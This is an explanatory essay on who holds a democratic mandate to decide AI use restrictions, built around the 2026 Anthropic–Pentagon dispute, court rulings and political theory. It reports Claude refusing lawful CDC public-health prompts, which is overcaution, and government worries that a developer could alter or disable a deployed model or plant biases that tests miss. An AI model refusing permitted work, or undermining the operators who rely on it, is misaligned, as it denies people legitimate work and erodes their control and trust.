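# Whose democratic mandate counts in deciding what AI systems may be used for

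## What use restrictions are and how the dispute over them arose

A use restriction is a rule that forbids using an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a given purpose. Most come from developers, the companies that train AI models and set the first terms for their use. Bans on fraud or harassment cause little argument, but bans that bind governments are often disputed because a company is then telling an army or a police force not to do something that the law may well allow. Officials can reply that elected bodies should settle such questions and that nobody elected the company. This reply relies on the idea of a democratic mandate, which is decision-making authority that a public has given through a fair procedure and can take back.

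The dispute escalated in the United States in early 2026. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025) wanted Anthropic to drop two rules on the use of its Claude family of AI models. The rules barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision. When Anthropic refused, the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

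This was an override, meaning a public body's act that removes or defeats a developer's use restriction, or penalises the developer for keeping it. What an override must do depends on whether the restriction is in a contract, in the model itself, or in software that monitors the model while it runs. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and the government was about which of these was at issue.

### Rules on paper

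The easiest use restrictions to find are the clauses in a document that developers usually call a usage policy or an acceptable use policy. Developers make this policy binding through their terms of service. If they let anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), they can put the restrictions in the copyright licence instead.

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, reviewed the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. The number depends partly on drafting, since Klyman grouped bans together only when their wording was nearly the same. Twenty-six of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited disinformation, and 26 prohibited harassment. But only seven mentioned weapons and seven mentioned surveillance, the two subjects of Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon. Among developers that kept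 their model weights private, Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses against 46 each for OpenAI and Cohere.

Newer comparisons are narrower. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) covers five developers. All five prohibit illegal activities, but only Anthropic and OpenAI address weapons development, and the policies of xAI, DeepSeek and Google are much shorter and broader. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares five families of downloadable models and lists a military restriction only for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model licence is evidently stricter than its terms of service, so it matters which document one reads. Neither paper repeats Klyman's count, so 127 is best read as a figure for spring 2024.

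Anyone can read a published policy, but developers often sell through cloud companies and other distributors under private contracts, and Klyman found it unclear how far those contracts alter the public rules. A developer can rewrite its public policy alone, whereas a negotiated contract changes only when both sides agree. Governments have some influence over the content of developers' policies. Chinese guidance of February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, while the European Union's AI Act requires developers only to disclose whatever policy they have.

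Removing a restriction of this kind means redrafting a clause and perhaps getting a signature, with no engineering work. The clause also doesn't physically prevent anyone from breaching it. A developer has to notice a breach before it can respond, typically by limiting the customer's queries or closing the account, and Klyman found that developers rarely explain how they enforce these restrictions.

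### Rules in the model and around it

Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests. They may remove dangerous material from the training data, or have people rate the model's answers and then train it towards the preferred ones (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written statement of principles called a "constitution". According to the federal appeals court opinion in the dispute, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and otherwise trains it on broad principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom.

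Restrictions trained into a model can't be read off its weights as a list of forbidden tasks. Outsiders learn what the model will refuse by asking it, and a published constitution describes only what the developer intended, which can differ from what the model does. Changing a trained restriction takes the weights, computing power and skill. Only the developer has all three for a closed model such as Claude, but anyone with the computing power and skill can retrain a downloadable model, even if the licence forbids it.

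Removing a use restriction is correspondingly laborious. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a parallel case, explains that Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Broad principles make removal even harder because there is no single line against surveillance to delete.

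A filter is a separate program, often a small model called a classifier, that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks some of them. The service's operator can see what the filter catches, but the user sees only a blocked reply and may not be able to tell whether the filter or the model's own training was responsible. The operator can loosen a filter or switch it off without retraining the model, so filters are the easiest technical restriction to remove for anyone who controls the machines they run on.

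### What applied to the government's version of Claude

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. The Pentagon got access to it through other companies' platforms. The table compares Claude Gov with the commercial product, based on the district court's description and, for the training of Claude Gov, on Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the appeals case.

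| Place of the restriction | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general policy | Fewer bans, but always including the two contested restrictions |
| Training | Standard safety training, under which Claude may refuse classified material | Different training, with better handling of classified material |
| Run-time filter | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and cannot intervene |

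The Pentagon's version of the policy was permissive in most respects. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and even offensive cyber operations. It still banned some uses, but the district court found the policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically. Anthropic could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model or read its prompts, so it would probably have learned of any violation from the press, if at all. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

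The D.C. Circuit emphasized how Claude is trained. The majority wrote that Anthropic admits it "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two courts reached opposite results under different statutes, but their descriptions of the technology are compatible, because a usage policy can be only a written document while the model is separately trained to refuse some requests.

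The factual question that would really divide them is whether Anthropic had also trained the two contested restrictions into Claude Gov. There is little public evidence on this. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, notes that the contents of Claude Gov's constitution are unclear, and infers that the model would refuse less than the commercial one but would still sometimes refuse, probably including requests that violated either restriction. This seems a reasonable guess. If it is right, the Pentagon might have won the contract language it wanted and then found that the model still refused.

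The government also worried about future models. Even if the deployed model does everything the Pentagon asks, the Pentagon will soon want its successor, which Anthropic will also have trained. At the oral argument in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", so it hardly mattered which version the court considered (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Katsas later wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

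Anthropic answers that the government tests each new model before using it. The district court found this persuasive, and noted that nothing in the Pentagon's own record explained why the tests would miss a hidden bias. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and of people. These tests should catch a model that refuses to plan a drone strike, but they are less likely to catch rare behaviour that no tester thought to provoke. That limitation applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". According to the government, Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Pentagon no longer trusted the people training its models.

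### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited an episode from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The district court attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. After the refusals, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no evidence that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even careless, or that it was dissatisfied with the fix.

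The refusals are very weak evidence of sabotage. No one at Anthropic had decided to obstruct the CDC. The most likely explanation is that safeguards meant for the general public could not distinguish disease specialists' questions from similar ones asked by someone trying to make a pathogen. Either the model's training or the commercial filter could have caused the refusals.

The episode better supports a more modest claim. The CDC had a lawful task and no quarrel with its supplier, yet it could not do some of its work and needed the supplier's help to fix this. Officials can read a contract clause beforehand and argue about it, but the CDC discovered these restrictions only when they blocked its work. Still, the CDC's problem did not involve surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was using a different product, which Anthropic had adapted so that it would not obstruct ordinary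 government work.

### From the July 2025 agreement to the orders of early 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, before the dispute began. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work while the two contested restrictions were in force. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It made awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI at the same time, as ASIS's *Anthropic Refusal* recounts. In August, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

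The talks that eventually failed began in the autumn of 2025. The Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic that it would have to accept an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets a government customer use an AI system for anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic dates the demand to September and says the Pentagon had never before objected to its use restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept two.

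Anthropic defended its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance on different grounds. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. Its objection to surveillance was partly technical, since Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main complaint was with the law. It told the Pentagon that existing statutes were not written with AI's ability to use large amounts of personal data in mind. A manufacturer has obvious standing to say that its product does not work well enough for a job, but it is less obvious why it should decide that the legislature has fallen behind. The phrase "all lawful uses" bears directly on that second issue because it makes existing law the only limit.

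Between early December and early March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts by email. Michael later declared that at a meeting on December 4 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two rules. This led to the charge that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic denies ever asking for one, and the district court found no evidence that it sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. The two accounts may well describe the same offer, which Anthropic could see as flexibility and a commander could see as having to call a supplier in the middle of a battle.

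On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* cites a senior official who said that an Anthropic executive had afterwards asked Palantir, a software company through which the military used Claude, whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. The district court could not tell from the record what had worried the executive, but it treated as undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the government acted, that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit gave the incident much more weight. It described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

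Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had made an all-lawful-uses clause compulsory in the Pentagon's AI contracts by a memorandum of January 9. The senior official told Axios that the two categories had wide grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate over individual cases or risk having Claude block something unexpectedly. The clause would have ended negotiation over the grey areas, but it would not have prevented unexpected blocking, because a contract term does not retrain a model. According to the same report, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary users' guardrails for Pentagon work, all of it then unclassified, and the official claimed that one of the three had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. The official also admitted that their models were behind Claude for specialised government work.

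Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that nobody has disputed in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from some or all defence work. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law under which it could treat Claude as essential and compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, as Anthropic has pointed out, because the first treats Claude as a danger and the second as indispensable. A designation would have removed Anthropic as a supplier without changing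 its restrictions. Only compulsion could have given the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude, and if the restrictions did extend into the training, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's engineers to remove them.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. In his statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeated an offer to help it move to another supplier. But he wrote that a few uses of AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

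At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders the President appoints. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, including civilian business. He put the democratic argument bluntly, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic said that night, in a statement reported in Axios' *Anthropic to take Trump's Pentagon to court over AI dispute* (2026), that no punishment would change its position on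 the two restrictions.

Hegseth signed designations, dated March 3, under two statutes. He relied on a four-page memorandum in which Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter its model during a war. The company received the notices on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

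## What a democratic mandate is

When Hegseth contrasted the American people with "unelected tech executives", he was claiming that he and the President had a democratic mandate and the executives did not. A democratic mandate requires authority over the matter in question, which a public must have given through a fair procedure and be able to take back.

One standard for "fair" comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry, which defines democracy as collective decision-making with "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". An election with one vote per adult meets this standard, and so does a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a seat. The definition applies to companies and international organisations as well as states, so it leaves open whether bodies other than governments can hold mandates.

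Mandates also differ in how much they leave to the representative. Under an imperative mandate, voters give their representative instructions and can dismiss one who departs from them, while under a free mandate the representative uses their own judgement. *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate* (2024) cites the historian of representation Bernard Manin, who found that no representative government founded since the late eighteenth century has made voters' instructions legally binding. The French, German and Italian constitutions forbid making them binding. So when an elected leader says that the people have decided something, the people have usually chosen who would make the decision rather than made it themselves.

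*Elections and Representation* (Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, 1999) describes a "mandate" view of elections, in which parties announce policies and citizens choose which ones they want and who should carry them out. If a party campaigns on banning autonomous weapons and wins, it can plausibly claim a mandate for the ban. If nobody raised the subject, the winner has at most a free mandate, which may or may not cover a ban.

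### What people confuse with a mandate

A lawful act may lack a democratic mandate. Elected legislatures make much of the law, but an act is also lawful when no law forbids it, and there may be no such law only because nobody foresaw the act. Suppose a country regulates wiretaps but not the sale of phone location records, since no agency could search enough of them to matter. Years later an agency buys the records and uses an AI system to reconstruct everyone's movements. This may be lawful, though no voter or legislator considered it. Anthropic made this kind of complaint about surveillance law. A policy can also have a mandate but be unlawful, as when a party wins an election on a promise that the constitution turns out to forbid.

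A policy's popularity doesn't give anyone a mandate to impose it. If three quarters of a country tell pollsters they want a ban on autonomous weapons, but the legislature never votes on one, nobody has a mandate to impose the ban, including a developer who agrees with the majority. Conversely, a government that won office by promising spending cuts keeps its mandate when the cuts become unpopular, at least until the next election.

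Legitimacy, the moral standing to make and enforce a decision, is harder to separate from a mandate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, some philosophers think legitimacy depends mainly on procedure, and others think it depends at least partly on the values a decision realises. A mandate concerns only procedure, so on the second view it is never enough by itself to make a decision legitimate. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Thomas Christiano (2011) describes a fairly elected legislature that bars one citizen, who has done nothing wrong, from voting in an election or two. Christiano argues that this decision has no authority at all, despite the legislature's mandate. A court could legitimately strike it down even though nobody had elected the judges.

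Private companies with enough power also need legitimacy, though perhaps not from an election. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that the right way to make power legitimate depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the process is. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, instead uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. This concept is useful, and a survey could measure it, but it can't replace the moral concept of legitimacy, because people can believe that a ruler who has deceived them rules rightfully.

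Finally, whether a body has a mandate is a separate question from whether its decision is right. Voters can authorise an unjust war. If Claude would misidentify targets, as Anthropic feared, then the company was right about autonomous warfare even though nobody had given it the authority to decide. A government that overrode the restriction would be making a mistake that it was entitled to make. Many people find this hard to accept in a case they care about, and they tend to say that the government "has no mandate" for a policy when they mean that the policy is bad.

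### Four questions for any claimant

The definition can be turned into four questions:

1. Who authorised the claimant, and how?
2. Does the authorisation cover this matter?
3. Can those who gave it withdraw it?
4. Are the people whom the decision binds or affects among those who gave it?

The first question is how many steps of delegation separate the public from the decision. A legislator is one step from the voters. A presidential appointee who delegates to a contracting office is several steps away. A longer chain still connects voters to the decision, but it makes control harder. *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate* points out that people can call their delegates back to renegotiate only when there are few levels of delegation and few decisions. Even a short chain is imperfect, because a body of research finds that representatives respond more to the wealthy than to the majority when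 the two disagree.

Scope is the most awkward question for AI. A model may be able to do things that nobody had heard of at the last election, so strict instructions from voters would be useless. The 2024 article gives the example of a government that promised to cut spending and then faced a pandemic, when people who couldn't work needed massive income support. Few voters would have wanted it to keep its promise. The article allows representatives to depart from their voters' will in four circumstances: conditions have changed, new information suggests that voters were mistaken about a policy's results, an alternative would be fairer to a minority, or they need a compromise to govern.

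A new AI capability easily counts as a change in conditions, so an elected government doesn't necessarily lack a mandate to use it just because voters never considered it. But a government that exercises this freedom has a duty to justify what it does. Voters can't judge whether a departure from what they voted for was reasonable if they never hear the reasons, which is a problem when the use is classified. A government's claim to authority over an unforeseen matter is weaker if it keeps its decisions secret than if it announces them.

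Mandates also differ in how easily they can be withdrawn. Voters can usually remove a government only every few years, and they have to judge everything it has done together. The article proposes letting them name a few priorities at the election and recall a representative who betrays these without a convincing justification. Neither elections nor recall can undo an irreversible act, so the power to withdraw a mandate is worth less for a war than for a tax. A developer's customers can cancel their contracts, but this only ends their own dealings with the developer. They never gave it authority over other people's uses and can't take that authority away.

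The fourth question is how much the people who gave the authority overlap with the people who live with the result. The two groups are largely the same in a national tax vote, but may hardly overlap in a decision to use autonomous weapons abroad. Theorists disagree about whether people should have a say in any decision that affects them or only in decisions that bind them.

The definition includes no rule for combining the answers. A claimant may do well on the first question and badly on the last, and how much that matters depends on why a democratic procedure gives anyone authority.

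### Why a fair procedure confers authority

It is easier to show that democracy is a good way to decide than to show that the losers must accept the decision. The encyclopedia's entry on democracy calls the first question justification and the second authority. It distinguishes three senses of authority. In the weakest, a state has authority if it is morally justified in forcing its decisions on people. In a stronger sense, its decisions create duties to obey. In the strongest, it has a right to rule, and its citizens owe their obedience to it. A government could therefore be justified in compelling a developer even if the developer had no prior duty to comply.

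One family of arguments starts from equal standing. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron begins with the fact that people disagree about how to arrange the life they share and can't all have their way. Giving everyone an equal say is a compromise that respects each person's view. One worry is that people also disagree about which democratic procedure to use, and a vote on that would need its own procedure.

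Christiano argues that people's interests deserve equal weight, but that everyone is biased and often wrong about what other people's interests are. Each person therefore has an interest in being able to see that society treats them as an equal, and because people disagree about one another's interests, the way to show this is to give everyone an equal say. Someone who disobeys the resulting decision puts their own judgement above everyone else's. On this view, an executive who defied a democratic law would wrong their fellow citizens even if the law was foolish.

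The same reasoning limits what a majority may do. If a legislature clearly violates the basic democratic or liberal rights of some citizens, it destroys the public equality that gave its decisions authority. Christiano argues that the authority then disappears, rather than remaining as one consideration to weigh against others. If it always kept some weight, one person's right to vote in one election might be too small to outweigh it, which he thinks seems wrong. Other limits do have to be weighed against the legislature's authority. For example, a citizen may have a duty to respect a vote for war but a stronger duty to the people under attack to oppose it. Of the two contested restrictions, the one on surveillance can involve the first kind of limit, because surveillance that silenced political opponents would undercut the government's authority at home. An objection to killing foreigners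 by machine would usually have to outweigh that authority.

A second approach holds that democracies have authority because they tend to decide well. The oldest argument for this is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, and they vote sincerely and independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. If 10,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, an average of 5,100 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 50. The majority fails only when the count falls about two standard deviations below that average, so it is right about 98% of the time. (The encyclopedia entry gives 99.97% for this example, which seems to be an error.) But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

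Nobody disputes the theorem, but voters influence one another and share biases and gaps in their information. AI may make this worse. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that AI systems shape the preferences democracies would need to regulate them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on diversity than on numbers. She draws on Lu Hong and Scott Page's result that a random group of limited problem-solvers typically beats a group of the best ones, because the best tend to think alike. Critics dispute both the result and its use in politics.

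David Estlund's version requires less. He argues that democratic decisions have authority because democracy decides better than a coin flip would, and better than any other system that all reasonable citizens could accept. The second condition excludes rule by experts, even competent ones, because reasonable people can reject any test of who the experts are. It would presumably exclude rule by developers as well. Anthropic may know more than anyone about how Claude fails, but that doesn't give everyone else reason to accept the company as a judge of military policy.

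The third approach is about domination, which means being subject to a power one can't control. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers theories that ground a state's legitimacy in benefits, merit or will, and prefers those that require the state's will not to be dominating. He argues that only a theory based on control ensures this, and that people must share control over the state on equal terms and with real effect. A rough test is whether people on the losing side of a decision can put the result down to bad luck. If they can see that their claims were weighed along with everyone else's, they have no reason to think a hostile will imposed the decision on them.

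These accounts often agree, but they can rank the same bodies differently. For example, three bodies might each claim the right to decide whether the police may use AI to monitor the meetings of a small religious minority. One is an elected legislature in which the minority loses every vote. Another is an assembly of 150 citizens, drawn by lot, who have spent a month with experts and witnesses. The third is a court that hears complaints from any individual.

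Waldron's argument favours the legislature, because every adult had an equal part in choosing it. But Christiano thinks a minority that always loses is not being treated equally, which weakens the legislature's authority over that group. Landemore's reasons favour the assembly, which is diverse and well informed, though most citizens had no part in it. Someone worried about domination might trust the court most on this matter, because it must answer a member of the minority even if the majority doesn't care, although a court that nobody could check would itself be a dominating power.

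None of these accounts would give a developer that refused to supply the system the strongest claim to decide, but the reasons for criticising it differ. On Waldron's account, the company has taken a say that nobody else has. Someone interested only in good decisions would first want to know whether its refusals correspond to real dangers. On the domination view, much depends on whether the police can buy a similar system elsewhere, since a supplier with many competitors has little power to impose its will. The slogan that elected people should decide relies heavily on Waldron's argument, which is probably the strongest of the three.

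### Should AI have democratic procedures of its own?

If existing governments score badly on some of the four questions, one response is to build new procedures for AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes four things that "democratising AI" can mean: wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits and democratic governance. The last is the one relevant to mandates, and the paper gives it priority because a public might decide that fewer people should have access to a system.

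In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes broader and deeper public participation in governing AI. He argues that the call for such participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimation, and that the participation itself duplicates existing governance, uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, and is morally short-sighted, creating oversights of its own. He also considers it the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it. He proposes instead to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government.

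The first two objections assume that power lies with the institutions that use AI. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, report that Himmelreich accepts that anything that coerces people or pervasively affects their lives needs democratic legitimation. But he thinks AI never has such an impact by itself, because it always works within an institution that already has the power. On this view, a police force that buys a surveillance tool already had power over people, and the public should control it as a police force.

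Wielinga and Buijsman reply that some institutions exist only because of their algorithms. A search engine, for example, could hardly affect anyone without its ranking system. They also point to government systems for detecting welfare fraud, which civil servants often choose without any political decision. These systems coerce people, so by Himmelreich's own standard they need democratic control. This seems right, though it supports his positive proposal as much as theirs, since he wants better control of civil servants.

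Himmelreich argues that the most marginalised people lack the time, money and connections to take part, which "taints the democratic process". Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who can't take part. They also think that participation has value even when it changes nothing. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), explaining an algorithm that divided goods among a group did not make people think it fairer. Letting the group discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may simply have learned that the division was already good. Even if people find a procedure fair, it doesn't follow that anyone has the authority to run it.

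A different reply is that an organisation can adopt democratic control by degrees. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale, the Democracy Levels, that measures how much power over a given decision has moved from a single authority, such as a company or a regulator, to a democratic process. The paper's preferred process draws a representative group by lot, gives it a defined task and lets it deliberate. The table follows the paper's example, in which someone must write rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

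| Level | What the democratic process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The company hears recommendations and interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The process writes rules that apply unless the company amends or vetoes them in a way fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds the company | The company can't veto the rules if they are feasible |
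| L4 | Starts automatically | A set condition, such as the launch of a new model, triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how to hold such processes |

The level does not measure quality, so Ovadya and colleagues ask separately whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. In one of their examples, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans in 2023 to propose and assess principles for an AI system. The company used the results to train a research model and later used one clause in training a released model. Because the group only informed the company, the exercise counts as L1. In another example, Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which counts as L4,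 but it was not designed to represent the public. A mandate, as the term is used here, requires both authority and representation of the public, so neither body had one.

Ovadya and colleagues consider the objection that governments should simply regulate AI, and answer that government action is crucial but insufficient. Companies know their systems better and can act faster, some governments are undemocratic, and AI crosses borders. This answers Himmelreich's charge of duplication fairly well for a consumer chatbot that no regulator has addressed yet. It is less convincing for a national army, which already has a legislature and courts above it. But in the army's case the executive is also the customer, and it has an interest in interpreting its own authority broadly. Himmelreich's remedy of making the executive more democratic would address this problem directly, if it could be achieved.

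Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, while accepting that democratisation may have drawbacks. Abiri's objection is harder to answer by improving the procedure. Abiri argues that a private company can make its use of power less arbitrary by copying public institutions, with written rules and appeals, but can't justify having that power at all. A binding assembly at L3 or above would partly answer this objection, because the company would have given up the power. But the company would still have chosen which public to ask, and it could hand over only decisions that were its own to make. For example, an assembly that could decide whether Anthropic sells Claude for autonomous warfare would have no authority over whether the Pentagon wages it.

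## The argument that elected government should override developers

Whether the Pentagon may use autonomous weapons is one question, and whether Anthropic must sell it the AI to run them is another. People who want to override developers usually argue from the first to the second. They rarely set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. What the state may do with AI is a public question.
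2. Public questions belong to bodies that answer to voters.
3. A developer's use restriction settles such a question.
4. Developers do not answer to voters.
5. So elected government may override the restriction.

Most people in the dispute, including many who admire Anthropic, accept premises 1, 2 and 4 in some form. The problems are mostly with premise 3 and the word "override".

### The advocates

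Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence contractor Anduril, makes the most popular form of this argument. In *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, Angelo (2026) reports Luckey's view that decisions about military AI must stay "in the hands of the people". Luckey thinks a defence company that goes further than the law requires in choosing its customers is asking for a "corporatocracy", in which executives control foreign policy.

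In a post quoted at length in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Luckey asks what "autonomous" and "defensive" would mean in a ban on autonomous weapons that exempts defensive ones. He asks whether it is defence to protect a ship during an attack that one's own side began, or to protect a carrier group parked off a country that regards its presence as aggression. If the carrier's guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically because no human could react in time, whoever decides whether the contract allows this is making military policy. More suppliers make the problem worse, and in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he warns that planners would have to check each operation against five companies' different versions of the limits.

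Unlike Luckey, David Gantt, a law student at Harvard, does not sympathize with the Pentagon. He agrees with both of Anthropic's restrictions and calls the supply chain risk designation "a brazen abuse of power". But in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) objects to what he calls "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use a critical technology. He accepts that sellers routinely and legally attach conditions to their products, but he is troubled by conditions on fundamental matters of privacy and national security set by people the public did not elect and cannot remove. He adds that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would not have learned what the administration wanted to do with AI. This is a good point, but it is a stronger argument against secret contracts than against restrictions,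 since a published contract would also have informed voters.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Gilad Abiri (2026) makes a scholarly version of the same complaint. Abiri praises Anthropic for explaining its principles so openly, but argues that explaining a decision is different from having the authority to make it. In Abiri's view, whether AI should pick bombing targets is a matter for legislatures, treaties and publics, and should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

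The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, bases its argument on accountability in war. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, says operational control can't rest with "a private permission structure". The best case for this is that voters can fairly judge leaders for a lost battle only if the leaders controlled how the army fought it. If a commander can say that a supplier's terms ruled out the best weapon, voters don't know whom to blame, and they have no vote on the supplier anyway. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

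### Does a refusal settle a public question?

Suppose a defence ministry wants software that lets drones choose and attack targets without a human decision, and no law forbids it. Ten companies could supply the software, and when one refuses, the ministry buys from another. The refusal determines only what that company's staff will work on. The ministry still decides whether to use the drones, the legislature can still ban them, and voters can still punish both.

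In 2018, Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Angelo reports that Luckey sees such refusals as leading to a world where Silicon Valley has more power over foreign policy than the president has. But Maven continued without Google, and Abiri notes that by March 2026, American forces striking Iran were relying on Palantir's Maven platform, which had Claude built into it.

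Now suppose only one company can make the software. If it refuses, the ministry can't have the drones until someone else learns to make the software. The ministry still has the authority to decide but can't carry out its decision, and for now the result is much the same as if the company had passed a law. Premise 3 is far more plausible here. How long the company's lead lasts probably matters more than the exact number of suppliers, because a three-month lead delays a policy, while a ten-year lead may in effect decide it. On the domination view, the longer lead is objectionable even if the company uses it wisely.

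AI companies can also agree to refuse a government demand together. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged Google, OpenAI and xAI to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demand, arguing that developers have leverage if they act together because there are few leading models. This was sensible advice for anyone who wanted the restrictions to work, but a joint refusal would also have made the restrictions much more like legislation. Someone who doesn't mind one company's refusal can therefore consistently object to a joint one.

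In a third version, the company objects to a use after the army has built its operations around the company's software. A refusal could then endanger people who relied on the software. AFPI has this case in mind. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

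The strength of this argument depends on when the restriction was introduced and what the supplier can do if the army breaches it. A supplier that adds a ban after the army has come to depend on its software is exploiting that dependence. If the ban was in the contract from the start, the army could have planned for it or bought something else. A supplier that can switch the software off during a battle has a much stronger veto than one that can only complain or sue.

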